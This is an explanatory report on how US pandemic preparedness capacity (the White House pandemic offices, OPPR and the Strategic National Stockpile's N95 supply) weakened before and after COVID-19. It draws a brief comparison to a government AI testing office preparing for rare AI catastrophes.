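# How United States pandemic preparedness weakened before COVID-19, and what it implies for government offices for rare AI catastrophes

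## What preparedness capacity is and who held it in the United States

Pandemic preparedness is the work a government does ahead of an epidemic so that it can spot the disease early, slow its spread and treat the people who catch it. In the United States this work falls to the White House, several federal agencies, the states, and many local health departments and hospitals. Several times between 1998 and 2020, Congress and the president responded to a frightening disease or attack by setting up offices, stockpiles and grant programmes, some of which shrank, closed or ran down over the following years. COVID-19 arrived at the end of that period and killed more than a million Americans. People still dispute how much this decline in preparedness contributed to the death toll.

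Preparedness capacity here means the people, authority, supplies, plans and working relationships that let a government act quickly in an emergency. Definitions of preparedness tend to be much wider. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security* (2017), by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, includes health and non-health capacities at every level from the village to the globe. The narrower definition works better for tracing a decline in one national government.

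### Three kinds of capacity

Preparedness capacity comes in three kinds (coordination, supplies, and skilled people who know one another), and they wear out in different ways.

Coordination means that someone has the authority to call the departments together, settle who does what, and maintain a plan the departments have agreed to. It costs little, mostly salaries, and a president can abolish it quickly with little public notice. Olga Jonas, who coordinated the World Bank's response to avian influenza, argued in *Pandemic Risk* (2013) that good coordination does not arise by itself in an emergency, and gave the 2009 influenza pandemic as an example. Human-health and animal-health authorities had not agreed on a name, which would have cost nothing, and "swine flu" stuck. More than twenty countries restricted pork from Mexico and the United States, although pork apparently carried no risk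 of infection, and the American pork industry lost over $1 billion between April and October. Some of those governments may have welcomed a pretext, since, as Jonas also notes, trade restrictions on disease grounds are open to abuse.

Supplies are the drugs, vaccines, masks and ventilators in a warehouse. Officials can count them, so a shortage of masks is much easier to prove than a loss of coordination. The Congressional Research Service's *National Stockpiles* (2020), a briefing by Congress's own research staff, notes that replacing used and expired items takes regular funding from Congress, so a single large purchase protects people only until the items expire. An agency can avoid this by holding contracts instead of goods, an approach called just-in-time. This is cheaper, but it fails when commercial stocks run out or factory workers cannot come in, and a pandemic can cause both at once.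 Holding the goods, called just-in-case, guarantees delivery but takes more money and staff.

Skilled people take the longest to replace. An epidemiologist who retires takes away years of knowledge that no inventory lists, such as which laboratory responds quickly and whom to call there at night. Jonas describes even tacit knowledge of pandemics fading when officials stop discussing the risk. Money helps less here than it does with masks, because a government cannot order ten years of experience.

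The three kinds are also poor substitutes for one another. The World Bank's *Solidarity and Security in Global Heath* (2015), a speech on the lessons of the West African Ebola epidemic, uses the physician Paul Farmer's phrase "staff, stuff and systems" for roughly the same three kinds, though Farmer's "systems" covers more than coordination. In that epidemic, the standard Ebola test took three to four hours, yet patients in many places waited three to four days for a diagnosis. Treatment units with trained staff could shut down for lack of gloves or goggles. An audit of only one kind of capacity can therefore pass a system that will not work.

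### Who does what in a health emergency

State and local governments lead the response to emergencies in their own communities, and federal agencies step in when an emergency overwhelms them or spreads across too many jurisdictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) describes this division of labour. Much of the federal system described below comes from the 2006 law of the same name.

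The National Security Council (NSC) is the White House staff that coordinates security policy across departments. One of its units, the global health security directorate, handled epidemics and biological threats until the White House dissolved it in May 2018. The NSC's closeness to the president lets its staff summon departments that do not answer to each other, but it runs no laboratories and owns no masks. In 2022 Congress passed a law requiring a second White House body for the same field, the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR).

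The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) leads the federal public health and medical response, a role the 2006 law put in statute. But an epidemic soon involves borders, airports, schools and the armed forces, which the health secretary does not command. During COVID-19, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which is part of another department, took over allocating and delivering supplies from HHS's own stockpile.

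The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), an HHS agency founded in 1946, tracks and investigates outbreaks. It also passes federal money to state and local health departments through grants such as Public Health Emergency Preparedness, so much of the country's skilled staff depends on CDC without working there.

ASPR is the preparedness arm of HHS. The acronym originally referred to an official, the Assistant Secretary for Preparedness and Response, but since July 2022 it has referred to an agency, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. ASPR funds hospital preparedness, sends medical teams when states ask for them, and pays for late-stage development of new vaccines and drugs through a branch called BARDA. In its budget for fiscal year 2026, the Trump administration proposed eliminating some ASPR programmes and moving others to CDC and to a new assistant secretary.

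A medical countermeasure is any drug, vaccine, device or protective item that a government uses against a health emergency. The Public Health Emergency Medical Countermeasures Enterprise (PHEMCE), a group of experts from several federal agencies, decides which ones to buy. The group compares what the government holds with what it should hold, and these reviews guide purchases several years ahead.

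The Strategic National Stockpile (SNS) holds the goods themselves. HHS started it in 1999 as a store of vaccines and antidotes against biological and chemical attack, and in 2002 Congress gave it its present name and widened its purpose to other public health emergencies. CDC managed it until October 2018, when ASPR took over. A state governor typically requests the goods, the first of which should arrive within twelve hours, and the state pays nothing. Before COVID-19 the stockpile held about $8 billion worth of material, from smallpox vaccine, which no city would keep for itself, to ordinary protective equipment. *Public Health Preparedness* (2022), an audit by Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), shows that the stockpile was also used for natural disasters and disease outbreaks, including Hurricane Katrina in 2005, H1N1 influenza in 2009, Ebola from 2014, Zika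 in 2016 and then COVID-19.

### Permission and money

Federal programmes need two different laws. An authorisation permits a programme to exist and describes what it should do, and an appropriation gives it money, usually for one year. Confusing the two can make a programme seem more or less secure than it is. Audits also often refer to obligations, which are binding commitments to pay, such as signed contracts. An agency must obligate the money Congress has appropriated before it can buy anything with it.

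The 2006 law shows that Congress can keep funding programmes after their authorisation expires. Congress renewed the law in 2013 and 2019, but many of its provisions expired in September 2023 or earlier. A renewal was included in a spending bill introduced in December 2024 but not in the version that passed. Much of the work continued because most of the expired provisions only authorised spending, and Congress kept funding several of the programmes, including the main grants to health departments and hospitals. A few provisions had legal effects beyond authorising spending, such as the power to reassign certain state and local staff temporarily during a declared emergency. Those needed a separate extension, which ran to September 2025.

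So the expiry of a preparedness law may do very little damage. A programme with every approval but no funds does more harm and gets less notice. The clearest example comes from abroad. After the avian influenza scare, Guinea, Sierra Leone and Liberia had preparedness plans that would have cost a combined $26 million in 2007, but according to the World Bank speech, no investor came forward. Seven years later, Ebola struck those three countries hardest.

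Congress can also pass a supplemental appropriation, which is money outside the regular annual budget. COVID-19 supplementals paid for new outbreak forecasting at CDC and new supply-chain work at ASPR. Such money comes fast and in large amounts, but when it runs out, an agency needs another source of funding to pay the people it hired.

### Five scares and a phrase

The scares that drove American preparedness spending were the anthrax letters of 2001, avian influenza in 2005, the H1N1 influenza pandemic in 2009, Ebola in 2014 and COVID-19 in 2020. The laws that followed reflected these scares. After H1N1, which had mostly affected children, the 2013 renewal added provisions on children's medical needs. The 2019 renewal came after Ebola and Zika and added several CDC infectious disease programmes. A 2022 law addressed the coordination, supply and data problems of COVID-19.

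This pattern is usually called the cycle of "panic and neglect". *Breaking the cycle of panic and neglect* (2025), a journal editorial, describes how countries step up their efforts during an outbreak and withdraw the resources once the immediate threat subsides.

It is uncertain who first used the phrase "panic and neglect". Jim Yong Kim, then president of the World Bank, was using it by early April 2017. Devex's *Pandemic response a cycle of panic and neglect, says World Bank president* reported that he told a conference in Oxford that this is "what happens every time". He was complaining that support for the bank's new pandemic financing facility had fallen to two donors. Seven weeks later, the working group on financing preparedness put the phrase in the title of its report, and Kim repeated it at the launch, according to the World Bank (2017). The phrase then spread widely. Abhas Jha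 of the World Bank noted that Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus, the head of the World Health Organization, used it at the Munich Security Conference on 15 February 2020, when the COVID-19 epidemic was still mainly in China.

The idea is at least a decade older than that, and some early versions are American. Stephen Morse, in *The US pandemic influenza implementation plan at six months*, described earlier planning as often "optimistic neglect" and credited the national strategy of November 2005 and the plan of May 2006 with considerable progress. In 2007, *A preparedness trifecta*, from CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, warned of "preparedness fatigue" turning into lethargy after Congress and the Bush administration cut $650 million from that year's pandemic funding. The fatigue had set in without an epidemic coming and going, because officials had got used to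 the threat of one.

Jonas saw the same thing internationally and called it "pandemic fatigue" and a "stop-go pattern". The response to avian influenza had raised $2.6 billion in grants, $1.6 billion of it from the United States, but from 2008 funding for human and animal health services fell sharply while the virus kept circulating. Writing again during the Ebola epidemic, Jonas (2014) argued that the swings in funding are unrelated to the level of risk. If anything, they run opposite to it, since risk rises as public health services deteriorate. In 2016, the political scientists Andrew Price-Smith and Jackson Porecca proposed a "fear-apathy cycle", which Duck of Minerva's *Revisiting the Fear-Apathy Cycle in Global Health in Light of COVID-19* (2020) took up again.

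The phrase "panic and neglect" only partly fits the United States. It describes the timing of attention well, but it does not explain why one kind of capacity is lost and another is kept. Kim and the working group were thinking largely about donors and about governments short of tax revenue, and the United States is neither poor nor dependent on aid. Some of the American effort also followed a schedule. The 2013 and 2019 renewals came four and five years after the outbreaks that shaped them, which is rather late to be a panicked response. "Neglect" suggests that all support falls together, but the stockpile's budget grew in years when its supply of masks did not recover. Some cutting back after an emergency is also sensible, because a field hospital without patients does not need to stay open.

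*Epidemic Failure*, a 2021 paper published in German, adds two phases to the cycle: arrogance and denial before the panic, and analysis and self-criticism after it. The second addition matters for the United States, where there were always plenty of inquiries. *The Evolution of Vigilance and Its Atrophy Preceding the COVID-19 Global Pandemic* (2022) found that vigilance had declined to varying degrees in the countries it assessed, so the pattern is not confined to one country. Sharma, Bertozzi and colleagues judge in *Responding to Pandemic Risk*, published in a 2026 World Bank volume, that the cycle has survived even COVID-19.

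### Rare-risk offices

A rare-risk office is a government body whose main purpose is to prepare for a severe event that may not happen for years or decades. The global health security directorate was one. CDC as a whole is not, because it deals with food poisoning and seasonal influenza every year. ASPR falls somewhere in between, because its medical teams regularly respond to hurricanes.

Jonas assumes, for illustration, a 1 percent chance each year of a severe influenza pandemic costing about $3 trillion. The expected loss is then 0.01 × $3 trillion, or $30 billion a year, and it is the same in a quiet year as in a frightening one. Yet if the years are independent, the chance of a decade without such a pandemic is 0.99^10, or about 90 percent, so most people who run an office for a risk this rare will leave without ever having faced the event it exists for. The real probability could well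 be higher or lower than 1 percent, but any figure near that gives a similar result. Peter Sands, who chaired the working group, wrote that sustained funding is difficult because "the mark of success is that nothing happens", though in most years no pandemic would occur even if the office were useless.

The Commerce Department's AI testing office, founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and known since 2026 as CAISSI, is in a similar position when it works on AI catastrophes that have not occurred. It too needs scarce specialists, a secure place in the bureaucracy and annual funding. The pandemic offices and stockpiles have already faced these problems for two decades, with auditors reviewing them for much of that time.

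## How the White House pandemic office was opened and closed, 1998 to 2026

Since 1998 the White House has had a series of small pandemic units with different names, attached to different councils, with gaps of roughly two to seven years between them. Presidents of both parties have closed such units. In December 2022 Congress tried to end this pattern by writing an office into law, but within three years that office had no staff.

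| Date | President | What happened | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | Clinton | The NSC gains a health and security office | Kenneth Bernard joins the staff in August |
| 2001 | George W. Bush | The new administration closes it | Change of president |
| 2002 | George W. Bush | A biodefense office opens on the Homeland Security Council | The September 11 attacks and the anthrax letters |
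| 2009 | Obama | The office disappears and three NSC directorates share its work | Merger of the two councils' staffs |
| 2016 | Obama | The NSC gains the global health security directorate | Ebola in West Africa |
| May 2018 | Trump | John Bolton dissolves the directorate | Reorganisation of the NSC |
| January 2021 | Biden | The president restores it by executive order | COVID-19 |
| December 2022 | Biden | Congress requires OPPR, which opens in 2023 | COVID-19 |
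| Mid-2025 | Trump | The last staff leave OPPR and the NSC's biosecurity directorate | Staff cuts and reorganisation |
| July 2026 | Trump | One official takes over OPPR | Ebola and other outbreaks |

### From Clinton's office to Ebola

Kenneth Bernard, a physician and rear admiral in the US Public Health Service, joined Clinton's NSC staff in August 1998, according to a Defense Science Board biography. He went on to lead a new health and security office there, which George W. Bush's administration closed in 2001. Roll Call's *White House preparedness for pandemic threat has faltered across four presidencies*, published early in the COVID-19 pandemic, describes a pattern that began then, in which new presidents disbanded the unit they inherited and hurried to rebuild it when a biological threat appeared.

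The anthrax letters of autumn 2001 prompted the Bush White House to bring the office back. Tom Ridge, who ran homeland security there, asked Bernard to return. "Suddenly, they recreated an office with five people," Bernard later told PBS NewsHour. The new office was part of the Homeland Security Council, a White House staff separate from the NSC, and Bernard became its senior director for biodefense in November 2002. The job differed somewhat from his old one, since the biography describes it almost entirely in terms of terrorist attack. Robert Kadlec, a physician and Air Force colonel, succeeded him.

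Obama merged the two councils' staffs soon after taking office in 2009. The merger eliminated the biodefense directorate, a change criticized in an early commentary in The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet. The directorate's work went to three NSC directorates that dealt with resilience, international development and nonproliferation, none of which focused mainly on health security. The administration did not restore the biodefense directorate in response to the H1N1 influenza pandemic, which began that spring.

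Responsibility was by then spread thinly. Randall Larsen, a retired Air Force colonel who advises the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, counted some 60 Senate-confirmed posts in 2015 whose official duties included biodefense or outbreak preparedness. None of the people in those posts worked on it full-time. The count excludes NSC staff, who don't need Senate confirmation, but the NSC had no dedicated health directorate in 2015.

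This arrangement caused problems in 2014, when Ebola spread in West Africa. Jeremy Konyndyk, who led the humanitarian response of the US Agency for International Development (USAID), describes the confusion in Just Security's *Lessons Ignored*. Several parts of the NSC each handled part of the strategy and dealt with different departments, and none could see the whole strategy. Federal policy on screening travellers had gaps, so several governors imposed quarantines on medical workers returning from West Africa.

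In October Obama appointed Ron Klain to coordinate the response, and the government soon had a policy the states accepted. Travellers from the affected countries would land at one of five airports and go through health screening, and local health departments would then monitor them for 21 days. Carrying this out took the aviation regulator, the border service, CDC, HHS and county health staff, none of which could give orders to all the others. CSIS's *Health Security Downgraded at the White House*, a 2018 commentary from a Washington think tank, calls even Klain's appointment late.

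The White House created the global health security directorate to make Klain's temporary arrangement permanent, almost certainly in 2016. Beth Cameron, its first head, gives that year in The Washington Post's *I ran the White House pandemic office. Trump closed it* (2020), and CSIS specifies the autumn. Konyndyk also places the directorate after the epidemic. The Sabin Center for Climate Change Law's *NSC Directorate for Global Health Security and Biodefense Dissolved* gives 2014, probably because that was the year of the outbreak and of Klain's appointment.

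### Who and what moved in May 2018

The directorate survived the change of president in 2017. Cameron, a civil servant, stayed until that March and briefed the incoming advisers, and Rear Admiral Tim Ziemer then took over. John Bolton became national security adviser in April 2018 and began reorganising the staff. Tom Bossert, the homeland security adviser, left first. Ziemer left on 8 May, the day the Democratic Republic of the Congo declared a new Ebola outbreak. CSIS dates his departure to 9 May, but Williams's *Head of Global Health Security Ousted from White House* and a news report carried by Homeland Security Today both give 8 May.

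Ziemer stayed in government, moving to USAID. He was overseeing its humanitarian work, including coronavirus programmes, when Igoe (2020) reported in *USAID humanitarian leader Tim Ziemer to resign* that he would leave that June. But nobody took over his old post, and Homeland Security Today reported that no senior official now worked solely on global health security.

Most of his staff stayed in the White House, as CSIS acknowledged within weeks. The Sabin Center names two units that received them, one for weapons of mass destruction and one for international organisations. Tim Morrison soon afterwards led the first, the counterproliferation and biodefense directorate. In *No, the White House didn't 'dissolve' its pandemic response office*, he writes that it combined the directorates for arms control and nonproliferation, terrorism with weapons of mass destruction, and global health and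 biodefense. Neither account gives the number of staff who moved to each unit.

The merger changed the health specialists' access to senior officials more than it changed staffing. Cameron's team had reported to a senior response coordinator on the NSC staff, and to both the national security adviser and the homeland security adviser. After the merger, the health specialists were directors, a rank below senior director, and their chief was also responsible for nuclear, chemical and other weapons. They could still write good memos, but they had a harder time getting them to the president's advisers.

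Coordination across departments then left the White House. In September 2018 the president announced a National Biodefense Strategy covering natural, deliberate and accidental threats. HHS would lead it, according to the American Hospital Association's *Administration unveils biodefense strategy* (2018). An accompanying memorandum put the health secretary, Alex Azar, in charge of a Cabinet-level steering committee. Azar passed the daily work to Robert Kadlec, the head of HHS's preparedness arm, who had held the biodefense post in the Bush White House.

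HHS was a defensible choice. It already led the federal medical response by law, it employed far more specialists than the NSC ever had, and Kadlec had worked on the subject at both the White House and HHS. Its weakness was that it ranked no higher than the other departments. Larsen told Roll Call that Kadlec had less influence as an assistant secretary than in his earlier White House job. Bernard said that the health secretary "has no sway over the secretary of Defense", who probably would not return the call. Bernard had run the kind of office he was defending and may have exaggerated, but the steering committee did depend on Azar to summon Cabinet members who did not answer to him.

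### The Cameron and Morrison dispute

The merger drew objections from the start, before COVID-19 emerged. Ten days after Ziemer left, two Democratic senators wrote to Bolton for an explanation (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren, Murray Demand Answers on Departure of Top White House Global Health*, 2018). In November 2019, according to PolitiFact, a bipartisan group of lawmakers and experts recommended restoring health security leadership at the NSC. On 18 February 2020, 27 senators asked for a new global health security expert there. The disagreement became a public quarrel in March 2020, when Cameron and Morrison published opposing articles in the same newspaper three days apart.

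Cameron compared the directorate to a smoke alarm. Its staff watched outbreaks abroad and warned senior officials when one looked unusual. They tracked a yellow fever outbreak in Angola that threatened to use up the world's limited vaccine stock and later, shortly before Trump's inauguration, H7N9 influenza in China, which killed many of the people it infected but spread poorly between them. Cameron argued that when the new coronavirus appeared, there was "no clear White House-led structure" and the country lost time, whereas a directorate would have pressed the agencies on testing, laboratory capacity and protective equipment before shortages appeared.

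Cameron's article also acknowledged that biological experts remained in the White House and that nobody could assess the full effect of the 2018 decision. It left open whether Bolton had meant to make pandemics a lower priority or simply wanted a smaller staff. Later retellings tend to leave out these concessions.

Morrison answered that no office had closed. He said the NSC staff had quadrupled since the Clinton years to nearly 400 people, and that critics including the former defence secretary Robert Gates and members of the Obama administration thought it too large and too involved in operations. He argued that nuclear, chemical and biological threats overlap, so combining their specialists made the team stronger. By his account, the combined team then drafted the biodefense strategy and the memorandum, prepared an executive order on modernising influenza vaccines, and coordinated the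 American response to Ebola in Congo. He added that later cuts to the NSC had spared the biodefense staff.

Bolton made much the same case more briefly, saying that streamlining had not harmed biodefense, that global health had remained a top priority, and that the NSC's experts had been critical in handling the Congo outbreak. Konyndyk replied in Just Security that global health programmes mostly address continuing problems abroad, such as AIDS and unsafe childbirth, and do little to prepare American hospitals for a pandemic. He added that the Congo outbreak had posed no real threat inside the United States, and that many health experts had criticised the American response to it. His main point was that an organisation's structure shows what its leaders care about, and that the NSC's new structure had scattered the pandemic specialists among units with other priorities.

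Morrison has the better evidence about what happened to the staff. CSIS, which opposed the decision, also reported that Ziemer's team was still in the building. The claim circulated in 2020 that the pandemic team was fired is wrong for everyone except possibly Ziemer. An NSC spokesperson said he left "on the warmest of terms", while others said he was pushed out. Morrison slightly oversimplifies in describing a single merged unit, since some of the staff apparently went to the international organisations unit.

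The biodefense strategy is evidence for both sides. In May 2018 CSIS complained that it was already nine months overdue, and it came out four months after the merger, so the new arrangement could finish a large project involving many departments, though some of the drafting may well predate the merger. The strategy also gave HHS the lead, which Morrison thought finally created real accountability. But this meant the merged directorate's main product moved coordination away from the staff best placed to provide it.

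The evidence on seniority favours Cameron and Konyndyk. Morrison held a senior post with biodefense in its title, so the claim that nobody senior was responsible goes too far. But Morrison's article does not name anyone of that rank who worked on epidemics full time, and its list of the team's products does not answer the complaint about access. White House specialists also had less power to call departments together with HHS in the lead, so preparedness capacity fell in 2018. How far it fell is much less certain, and whether the change caused deaths is a harder question. Roll Call, which was sympathetic to the critics, still doubted that a directorate would have made the Cabinet learn from a 2019 pandemic exercise.

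Both sides had a stake in the dispute. Cameron and Konyndyk had served under Obama, and Morrison and Bolton were defending their own decisions. The Daily Signal had complained when Obama's merger of council staffs absorbed a biodefense directorate, but its article *The Truth About the Charge That Trump ‘Eliminated’ White House Pandemic Office* (Lucas, 2020) presented Morrison's account sympathetically. People's views of such mergers seem to depend a good deal on which president carries them out.

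### Bernard's explanation

Explanations differ for why the office was repeatedly closed. CSIS attributed the 2018 decision to politics, with Bolton consolidating power and attacking Obama's legacy. Bernard thought it more likely that Bolton had barely noticed the office, because security officials do not see health as part of their field.

Bernard had made this argument for years before COVID-19. In a 2013 essay that Roll Call quotes, he wrote that security officials had learned very little about pandemics at their policy schools, war colleges or the FBI academy, and resented being told to treat them as urgent. Larsen had met the same resistance as a professor and department chair at the National War College. Since the 1970s, American officers have learned to divide national power into diplomacy, information, the military and the economy. Larsen tried for years to add public health to the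 curriculum.

Both sides were partly at fault. CISAC's *Health and National Security*, the abstract of a talk Bernard gave at Stanford, describes the two professions as tribes with different ideas of what matters. It includes the question of how anyone could rank political instability in Ukraine or Libya against an earthquake and cholera in Haiti. Its advice to public health officials is to temper their own tribal convictions and win over the defence and foreign policy staffs, which have the power and the money.

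This explanation fits the record from 1998 to 2018 fairly well. The office closed under presidents of both parties, so party alone cannot account for the closures, and it returned only after anthrax or Ebola had made disease look like a security problem. Another cause was that new leaders rearrange the staffs they inherit. The closures of 2001 and 2009 followed the arrival of a new president, and that of 2018 followed the arrival of a new national security adviser. In 2009 and 2018 the office closed as part of a general reorganisation, which could happen without anyone making a decision about pandemics. Bernard's account helps explain why health was so often among the areas cut when leaders reduced the number of offices.

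In 2020, Cameron told Roll Call he was willing to bet that whoever was in the White House next would have a dedicated pandemic team. Bernard, also speaking to Roll Call that year, guaranteed that the security officials would "run the other direction" once COVID-19 was over. Cameron's prediction came true on 20 January 2021, Biden's first day in office, when he signed an order restoring the NSC directorate, as PolitiFact's *Biden restores White House office for global health security* reports.

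### OPPR and what the law required

Any president can revoke an executive order, so Congress went further and established OPPR by statute. The PREVENT Pandemics Act, which became law on 29 December 2022, placed it in the Executive Office of the President. The White House (2023) called OPPR a "permanent office" when it announced the launch in July 2023. Paul Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general and physician, led it.

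Parts of the law, U.S. Code's *Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy*, appear to address the problems of 2018. The director is the president's principal adviser on pandemic policy and a member of the National Security Council itself. He or she gives strategic direction to the heads of departments, leads on the National Biodefense Strategy in consultation with the health secretary, and co-chairs PHEMCE, the group that advises on medical countermeasures. A working group under the director includes Defense, Homeland Security, HHS and the White House budget office. On paper, this restored the senior voice that Cameron missed and gave it more authority than Cameron's own post had.

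Congress gave the director a year to review federal strategies and after-action reports, and eighteen months to report to two congressional committees, with a new report due every two years after that. The director must also appoint a liaison to industry within ten days of the start of a federal response to a serious outbreak.

But the law does little to ensure that there is a director. The president appoints one without Senate confirmation, which avoids long vacancies but also means there is no hearing at which senators might ask about a vacancy. The section sets no deadline for filling the post, provides no money, and imposes no penalty for leaving the office empty. It lets the director appoint "not more than 25" employees but sets no minimum. Nearly all the duties fall on "the Director", so when the post is vacant, no official in the office is responsible for carrying them out.

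Trump had said during the 2024 campaign that he would disband the office. *Biden health officials say they built up US pandemic defenses*, an Associated Press story carried by AM 920 The Answer, quotes him calling it "a very expensive solution to something that won't work". The complaint about cost is hard to reconcile with the office's limit of 25 employees. His doubt about whether it would work was fairer, since the office was about a year old and had not faced a pandemic. In the end, Trump did not need Congress to repeal any law.

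### How OPPR emptied

Counts of OPPR's staff at its height differ. NOTUS's *The White House Is Back in the Pandemic Preparedness Game. Barely* reports 15 employees in 2024, while a former leader of the office wrote in Think Global Health that the team had more than 20 people. Both could be right, because the law lets the director borrow staff from other agencies and use consultants as well as hire employees. Former officials quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump aims to rebuild defenses against bioweapons as AI fears rise* (2026) said up to 30 people worked on biological security across the whole Biden White House.

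The new administration inherited only six OPPR staff in January 2025, and all six had gone by the end of June. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that the White House removed them, while NOTUS and Think Global Health write that they left.

According to Think Global Health, Gerald Parker, a former commander of the Army's infectious disease research institute, was never appointed to head OPPR and instead became the NSC's senior director for biosecurity and pandemic response. Reports in February 2025 had named him as OPPR's head. STAT's *Top White House pandemic preparedness official resigns, officials say* (2025) describes infectious disease experts' relief at the news, and NOTUS still called him OPPR's leader in July 2026. Think Global Health's account is more reliable on this point because its author had helped to run OPPR. The post that Congress had created therefore stayed vacant for about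 a year and a half, while Parker led a unit that any president could abolish.

Parker resigned in July 2025, after most of the small NSC team had left, and both units were then empty. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that for some time the White House relied on a changing group of people: a junior fellow without a security clearance, a part-timer from the research organisation RAND, two CIA employees with little background in the field, and an Air Force doctor. This account comes from anonymous former officials, and the White House did not address questions about the staffing changes. A less partisan source, the Center for Global Security Research (2026) at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, also noted in an April 2026 workshop report that the government had stood down central coordination of biosecurity in the White House.

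The administration says the work continues elsewhere. A spokesperson told NOTUS that the NSC, the Homeland Security Council and the Domestic Policy Council were "together handling pandemic preparedness functions", in close partnership with the agencies. The Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* makes the best case for this arrangement. A separate OPPR had split pandemic preparedness from the rest of biodefense, which was already in the NSC. Presidents since the 1918 influenza have organised this work in different ways, and a reorganisation alone does not prove that preparedness has declined.

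That is a good argument for moving an office, but it is weaker because the NSC did not keep people to do the work. The Atlantic Council criticises the staff cuts for this reason and recommends hiring more people. The defence of 2018 relied on specialists who had stayed in the building and could point to their work. Those specialists left in 2025, and naming three councils does not show who does the job.

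Some policies ran late. The administration ordered that a revised rule on screening buyers of genetic material be issued by August 2025, but it had not appeared a year later. New guidelines on gain-of-function research, which alters pathogens in ways that can make them more dangerous, also missed their deadlines and came out in the summer of 2026. A former official told NOTUS that the staff responsible kept turning over. A White House official replied that the Biden-era policy had been inadequate despite all the people who worked on it. These delays are weak evidence by themselves, since the biodefense strategy was nine months late in 2018, when Ziemer's directorate was fully in place.

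### One official, from July 2026

The White House began to refill the posts when outbreaks made the vacancies harder to justify. By July 2026 an Ebola outbreak in Congo was on course to become the largest on record, and the United States had dealt with measles and a cluster of hantavirus cases on a cruise ship. In early July Sara Brenner, a physician and former official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), took over OPPR. Rachel Idowu, a CDC epidemiologist who had worked on the 2014 Ebola response, returned to the NSC as director of bioresponse. Former officials told NOTUS that both were capable, but one added that nobody could run OPPR as "an army of one".

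Brenner was on loan from HHS, and the White House described the assignment as help with the current outbreaks. It did not mention preparing for the next pandemic, the main reason Congress had created the office. Under the law's timetable, a report to Congress was due at the end of June, days before Brenner's appointment. The NSC had OPPR's outbreak playbook, but former officials were unsure how closely anyone followed it. American Oversight (2026), a group that uses records requests to investigate the government, filed requests on 16 July to find out which plans were in force.

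The law did make this partial revival a little easier. OPPR still existed, with its powers and its director's seat on the NSC, so the White House only had to put someone in it. The advantage is small, because Biden had restored the earlier directorate in a day with only an order, and both revivals depended on the president wanting the office.

KFF's *Key Global Health Positions and Officials in the U.S. Government* still listed Brenner as OPPR's director on 10 November 2026 and showed the separate post of US coordinator for global health security as vacant. On 30 November the administration made Brenner acting commissioner of the FDA. ABC News' *Trump administration names RFK Jr. ally to lead FDA on temporary basis* (2026) does not mention who, if anyone, would run OPPR.

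## How the national stockpile ran short of masks while its budget grew

Unlike the White House pandemic office, the Strategic National Stockpile never closed, and Congress funded it every year. Yet it entered the COVID-19 pandemic with roughly an eighth of the N95 respirators that the government had set out to buy for it in 2006. The shortage was due partly to a lack of money, but more to the choice of what to buy.

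### From 100 million respirators to 12 million

HHS bought the respirators in response to the avian influenza scare. In 2006 CIDRAP reported that HHS would spend $162 million on medical supplies for the stockpile, including 100 million N95s, 50 million surgical masks and 6,000 ventilators. Orders of this size strained the market. *Massive stockpiling causes spot shortages of N95 respirators* describes hospitals struggling to fill small orders while the United States worked towards a stockpile of almost 104 million respirators and France towards one of 685 million. HHS later reported in *Pandemic Planning Update VI* that it had bought more than 150 million masks and respirators, which is consistent with the 2006 plan.

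The money for the masks came from emergency influenza funding, not the stockpile's regular budget, according to *Face masks in the national stockpile have not been substantially replenished* (The Press Democrat, March 2020). Whoever wrote the annual budget would therefore have to decide whether to replace the masks once they were used or expired.

The H1N1 influenza pandemic of 2009 used up most of the stockpile's N95 respirators. The National Academies' *The Strategic National Stockpile* (2016), a chapter from the record of a workshop with federal officials, reports that the stockpile sent out 85.1 million N95s and 19.6 million other pieces of protective equipment. It was the largest deployment in the stockpile's history. A CDC report cited in CBS News' *Face mask shortage in stockpile becomes political issue in election year* gives a higher total of about 98 million in two releases. On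 either count, the government distributed more than four-fifths of the respirators it had planned to hold.

Calls to replace the masks came almost at once. In mid-2009 the International Safety Equipment Association, the trade group for mask manufacturers, urged "immediate action" to restock and warned of significant shortages if another pandemic struck. Its members stood to profit, but the Association of State and Territorial Health Officials, which didn't sell masks, also recommended restocking in a federally funded 2010 report.

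Ten years later, very little had come of this. According to GAO, the stockpile held 12.6 million N95s and 30.8 million surgical masks in December 2019. Officials said that most of its protective equipment dated from the H1N1 response. The Press Democrat reported that another 5 million N95s had expired. Robert Kadlec, who ran the stockpile's parent agency, told a Senate committee that the stockpile held 35 million N95s, but health officials corrected the figure to about a third of that.

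Between 11 and 24 March 2020, the stockpile shipped about 12 million N95s and 30 million other masks in three rounds, according to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *The Strategic National Stockpile Was Not Positioned to Respond Effectively* (2023). These shipments used up about 90 percent of its supplies that were useful against COVID-19. The inspector general, the department's internal auditor, found no fault with the shipping itself; staff followed their procedures but ran out of supplies to send.

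A refilled stockpile would have run out too, though more slowly. During the pandemic, federal officials set a goal of holding 300 million N95s, which they considered a 90-day supply. At that rate, about 3.3 million a day, 12.6 million respirators would last not quite four days and 100 million would last a month. In March 2020, HHS announced that it would buy 500 million N95s over eighteen months, which was far too slow for a month's supply to last until enough arrived. In the Congressional Research Service report *The Strategic National Stockpile*, Kuiken and Gottron (2023) also conclude that demand would probably have exceeded a stock restored to its earlier level, since the stockpile was never intended to supply the whole country through a long emergency.

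### Whether Congress underfunded the stockpile

Official findings support both sides of the argument over whether Congress caused the shortage. GAO found that in most years since 2009, Congress gave the stockpile at least as much as the administration had requested. Regular appropriations rose from $522 million in fiscal year 2013 to $845 million in fiscal year 2022. The HHS Office of Inspector General, however, concluded that funding had not kept pace with the stockpile's duties and recommended seeking more.

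The growth looks smaller after adjusting for inflation. The figures below come from Kuiken and Gottron and leave out emergency money. Their total for 2013 is lower than GAO's.

| Fiscal year | Regular appropriation ($ million) | In 2021 dollars ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 596 | 729 |
| 2011 | 591 | 709 |
| 2012 | 534 | 629 |
| 2013 | 478 | 552 |
| 2016 | 569 | 633 |
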